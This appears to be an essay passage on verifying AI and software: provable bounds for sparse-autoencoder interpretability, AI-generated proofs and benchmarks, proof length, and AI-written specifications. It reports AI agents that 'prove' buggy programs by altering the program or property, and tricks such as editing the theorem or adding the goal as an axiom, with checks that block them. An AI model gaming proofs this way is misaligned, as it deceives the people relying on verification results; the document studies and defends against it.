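Researchers studying a language model often read a substitute for it, which *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) calls an interpretable replacement network. One common type, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the numbers in a layer of the model from a short list of active features. Another language model labels each feature in words, based on the texts that activate it. When researchers report that a model is "thinking about" a bridge, they have often inferred this from a feature of the replacement.

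The reading is only reliable if the replacement matches the original. For a sparse autoencoder R and a set H of possible states of a layer, the requirement is:

for every h in H, no number in R(h) differs from the corresponding number in h by more than δ.

Ladner and Althoff built H from the states that rephrased versions of a sentence produce, and used a verifier to find a δ it could prove. They worked mainly on GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model. In its first layer they proved a typical bound below 1, which is roughly as much as rephrasing a sentence changes the layer itself. The bound grew in later layers, until they doubted that the features still allow a meaningful interpretation. The largest errors they actually found also grew, so weakness in the verifier doesn't explain the increase.

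Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 with a method that rewards small provable errors cut the bound by about 90%. It also cut the average number of active features by 81%, to about 14, which makes the replacement easier to read.

The labels were still unstable. Only 2 to 3 of the 20 most active features for a sentence were provably retained under rephrasing, though more may survive than the verifier can prove. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low figure largely to GPT-2 itself, which predicts a different next word for 21% of even the mildest rephrasings. If the model's processing changes that much, the features in a faithful replacement should change too.

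Stability alone would be a poor goal, because a replacement that displayed the same 20 harmless features for every sentence would be perfectly stable and reveal nothing. The bound on δ therefore has to come first. Even a small δ doesn't guarantee that the list of features includes the one a safety auditor is looking for. The proofs so far also cover only single layers. Linking them into a proof about all of GPT-2 would require each layer's region to contain everything the previous layer can produce, and the region at layer 6 is about five times too small.

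### Where the inside is the subject

A network's internal concepts are the wrong standard for whether a pedestrian is present, because a person can be on the road without the network detecting them. Those concepts do matter for honesty, because Sifakis's formula for dishonesty refers to the agent's own knowledge.

Two language models could give identical answers to every question, including 1932 as the opening year of a bridge that opened in 1934. One learned the wrong date, while the other has the right date in its weights but outputs the wrong one. Only the second is dishonest, and no property of inputs and outputs distinguishes them. The argument from identical outputs therefore doesn't apply to honesty. Neither does the charge of circularity, because honesty requires a model's statements to match what the model itself represents as true.

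Here a more readable representation could supply part of the specification, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as knowing. A model might encode the right date in a form it can use to answer one question but not another, and people disagree about similar cases in humans. Researchers would also need a feature that tracks what the model represents as true, for every subject and every way of asking, and a proof that the feature matches the model. Ladner and Althoff's results on GPT-2 are an early step towards such a proof, but they cover only one layer of one small model and leave much unproven.

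## What cheap machine-written proofs change

If a shortage of proofs is the main obstacle to verification, making proofs easier to produce should lead to verified systems of every kind. If the main obstacle is a shortage of specifications, we should mostly see more verified systems of the kinds that already have them. Proofs have become easier to produce since 2025, which comes close to testing this, although nearly all of the new proofs concern ordinary code.

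### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean for vericoding, the writing of code together with its proof. The success rate for the easier task of proving that existing code is correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). Its 12,504 specifications come from programming exercises, older verification benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Most tasks require a single function, and solutions are typically under 100 lines. In one task, the program has to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and its value to equal the sum of the inputs. It doesn't include a method, such as carrying, so the AI has to work one out.

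Nine models tried the tasks, usually with five attempts each, and received the error messages from their failed attempts. In Tegmark's figures, a task counts as solved if any of the nine models solved it.

| Task | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Program and proof in Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Program and proof in Rust | 30.9% | 44% |
| Program and proof in Lean | 17.9% | 27% |
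| Proof only, in Dafny | 89% | 96% |

The 68% from 2024 was the score of a single model, so the fair comparison is with 89%.

These rates are already out of date. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 1,007 competitive-programming problems published in May 2026. The best model then, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code on the first attempt for 92% of the problems and a correct specification for 48%, but an acceptable proof for only 14%. By October, agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems arising from the benchmark's specifications. The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

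The hardest part of many of these proofs is finding a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. One program reverses the digits of a number by moving them one at a time from the end of the old number to the end of a new one. Starting from 123, the pair of numbers goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), then (1, 32), then (0, 321). The invariant is that moving the remaining digits across gives the same final answer from each of these pairs. Claude found this invariant and finished the proof in about two minutes.

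The comparison with May exaggerates the progress, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt per problem, while the agents could revise a proof up to 40 times. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore gave Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Opus may have seen the published answers in training, but nobody had written Lean proofs of the 1,325 theorems before. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model run at its lowest effort setting, proved all 50 of the theorems that had taken Opus the longest.

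For short programs, these results support Dodds's hypothesis that cost is the only obstacle to verification once a good specification exists, and that cost is now about a dollar.

### Signal

The largest piece of software verified mainly by AI is probably the core of Signal, the encryption protocol that also protects WhatsApp messages. Google DeepMind announced the result on 10 November 2026. Its agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean in four weeks. By comparison, the verified compiler CompCert took six years, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

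About 1.2 million of the lines contain the reasoning about the protocol. Another 5.3 million show that the compiled program's machine instructions behave as that reasoning requires. A compiler bug therefore can't invalidate the result, whereas it could if the proof covered only the source code.

According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. The specifications require, for example, that messages stay protected before and after an attacker temporarily gains access to a device. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, according to Libnanews' *Signal*, which is one line for every 250 lines of proof.

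The proofs assume the low-level cryptographic functions are correct, and they don't cover the whole app. If a user adds the wrong person to a group chat, that person still receives the messages.

The startup Axiom Math has produced an even larger body of Lean, about 16 million lines, but this code formalises a mathematical reference work (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*).

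### Finding a proof and the length of a proof

A proof can take a lot of work because it is hard to find or because it is long. AI makes proofs easier to find, but if the shortest possible proof is long, no search can find a shorter one.

With 300 copies in the stack of absolute values, a proof by cases would need 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many for any computer to write down, but the one-sentence proof still works. Better search helps a lot here because there is a short proof to find.

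A trained network may satisfy a property without there being a short proof that it does. When a network violates a property, the on/off settings of its ReLUs are always short evidence of the violation, because they are enough to recover a counterexample quickly. A proof that the property holds has to rule out every counterexample, and nobody knows whether a short one always exists. This is equivalent to the question of whether NP equals coNP, or whether every 3-SAT formula without a solution has a short, easily checked proof that it has none.

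Most complexity theorists believe that, in any system whose proofs are quick to check, some true properties of ReLU networks have only proofs whose length grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not settle whether they are right.

As with the NP-completeness result, the worst case may be unlike the networks people train. A conjecture by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI safety theory, suggests some grounds for hope. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

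The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this idea precise for reversible circuits, which are logic circuits whose input can always be recovered from their output. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence P(C) is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

1. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros.
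2. If C behaved like a random shuffle, each of these would have a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros.
3. About 2ⁿ of them should therefore do so. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture is that a reason always exists and is always short. More exactly, there is a fast checking algorithm V that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that

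- if P(C) is true, V accepts C with some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no π at all.

If V had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The 99% requirement makes it much weaker, but it also lets V accept a circuit that lacks the property. So even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only a short argument that is good evidence, which is less than a proof.

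ARC cares whether surprising properties have short explanations because a trained network has a surprising property, which is that it performs far better than a random one. If such properties do have short explanations, this one should too. Only a program would need to be able to use the explanation, so a network could be checked even if people couldn't understand it.

The conjecture appears to be still unproved and unrefuted in late 2026. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes restating it for very wide neural networks instead of circuits. ARC now has a more concrete goal, described in its *Competing with sampling*, of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of wide networks with random weights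 more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. This result doesn't guarantee anything about the worst case, and it applies to random weights rather than trained ones.

It is still unknown how long proofs about the networks in use need to be. The robustness properties that α,β-CROWN left unsettled for small vision transformers may have short proofs that a better tool would find, or they may have no short proofs.

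### Dodds's prediction

Dodds of Galois expected proofs to become easy to produce. Dodds predicted that people would then quickly verify every compiler and microkernel, but get stuck for lack of specifications, because even Claude can't tell people what to want.

Verification work since then fits the first half of the prediction fairly well. Signal's core and Microsoft's SymCrypt library are both cryptography, which is on Dodds's list of naturally specifiable software. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers turn published standards into formal specifications for the library's new Rust code and use AI agents to help with the proofs. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that a proof about the borrow checker of the Move programming language took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to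 six months without it.

"Every compiler" is still a long way off, and none of these projects is a web browser or a word processor. But the evidence for the second half of the prediction is weak. Proofs have been this cheap for less than a year, and people verify cryptography first partly because attackers target it. Investors don't seem to expect a halt. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes several startups that hope to verify much of the world's software, but notes that somebody must first write down how each application should behave.

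Software can be verified against a partial specification. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes how AI agents proved that parts of the decoder in a widely used C compression library never misuse memory, a requirement that applies to any C program. The work also exposed code that does arithmetic on null pointers, which the C standard leaves undefined. Before AI, few projects could justify the labour of such a proof. By reducing that labour, machine-written proofs extend verification to software that has no complete specification, as Rust's borrow checker does, but only for requirements that many programs share.

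None of these systems is a trained network that processes images or conversation. Both the opacity claim and the missing-specification claim would predict that.

### Specifications written by AI

An obvious workaround is to have AI write the specifications too. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a Python function with the description "Average the list after adding 1 to each element; l must be non-empty". The translation into Dafny has several parts.

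1. "Must be non-empty" becomes a condition on the input, that the length of l is greater than 0.
2. The function uses Python's built-in sum, which Dafny doesn't know. The AI reads the documentation and writes a definition: the sum of an empty list is 0, and the sum of any other list is its first element plus the sum of the rest.
3. "Average after adding 1" becomes a condition on the output, that the result equals Sum(l) / length(l) + 1.
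4. The program itself also has to be translated.

A mistake in any part can produce a valid proof of the wrong thing. Lahiri measured how often this happens using 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones, each with a stated property. An AI agent that handled both the translation and the proof "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. An agent given the goal of the proof can alter the program or the property until the proof succeeds.

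Lahiri then divided the work into stages and hid the goal from the translation stages. With Dafny as the verifier, this version gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92% of those verdicts were right. Most of the wrong ones came from mistaken conditions on the input.

Other measurements also find frequent errors:

- In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions by hand. Roughly 9% had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had one that AI had translated badly from another language.
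- Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another team's method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on a standard benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs came with no statement at all about what they should return. The original method didn't ask for one and relied on tests instead, so the fault lies in calling the programs "verified".
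- Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests.
- *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that verified 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programs. Only 6 of them passed the original tests. Another 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory, which their specifications didn't forbid.

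These rates come from different tasks and models, and GPT-5.5's 48% dates from May, so current models probably do better. Translation between two formal languages is already much more reliable. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate all 1,007 specifications in a new form, and their tests and reviews found no errors. But their work doesn't show how well the method performs when somebody has to write the specification from scratch.

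Part of the difference is that a formal original gives the translator something exact to match. For the same reason, a program can catch an AI agent that cheats only on the proof. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) lists the usual tricks, such as editing the theorem or adding the goal as an axiom. Serbanuta and colleagues blocked both by requiring that the theorem match the original character for character and that the proof use only Lean's three standard axioms.

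No such check exists for a translation from prose. Suppose someone wants to prove that a formal specification Φ matches an intention. A proof can only relate formal statements, so they must first write the intention as a formal statement Ψ. The proof can then show that Φ and Ψ are equivalent, but not that Ψ matches the intention, which is the same problem they started with. Having two AI systems translate the description independently and proving that the results agree would catch careless slips but not a shared misreading. If both systems take "average" to mean the mean and the user wanted the median, the proof will succeed even though both translations are wrong.

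### Examples for people to judge

People who can't read a formula can often see that one of its consequences is wrong. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least 0. For the list 5, 3, 7, the specification accepts the answer 0, and hardly anyone who saw that would approve it. Lahiri suggests that users check concrete cases like this instead of the formulas.

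AI can also choose the most informative examples to show the user. Suppose a user asks for a sorted list, and one candidate specification keeps duplicates while another removes them. For the list 3, 1, 3, the first requires the output 1, 3, 3 and the second requires 1, 3, so the user can eliminate one specification by choosing the correct output. Ten answers would be enough to narrow 1,000 candidates to one if each answer eliminated half of those remaining. This works only if the right specification is among the candidates.

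Known bugs can also be used to test specifications. DeepMind's team put two previously fixed bugs back into copies of Signal's code, and the system proved that both copies were insecure. This showed that the specifications were strong enough to exclude those two bugs, but it can't show that they exclude bugs nobody has thought of.

Dodds used a manual version of this method in meetings with clients. If a client wanted to allow one behaviour, Dodds would point out another that they would then have to permit. AI makes it much easier to work out the consequences, but the clients still have to decide, and they may disagree. For example, an AI system could find every invoice that two PDF viewers display differently, but that wouldn't settle which total is right.

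Pictures of streets are among the easiest examples to judge, since most people can tell at a glance whether one shows a pedestrian. But each answer settles only one image, as with labelled photographs. Answers about a piece of text are less stable, because they depend on who reads it and where.
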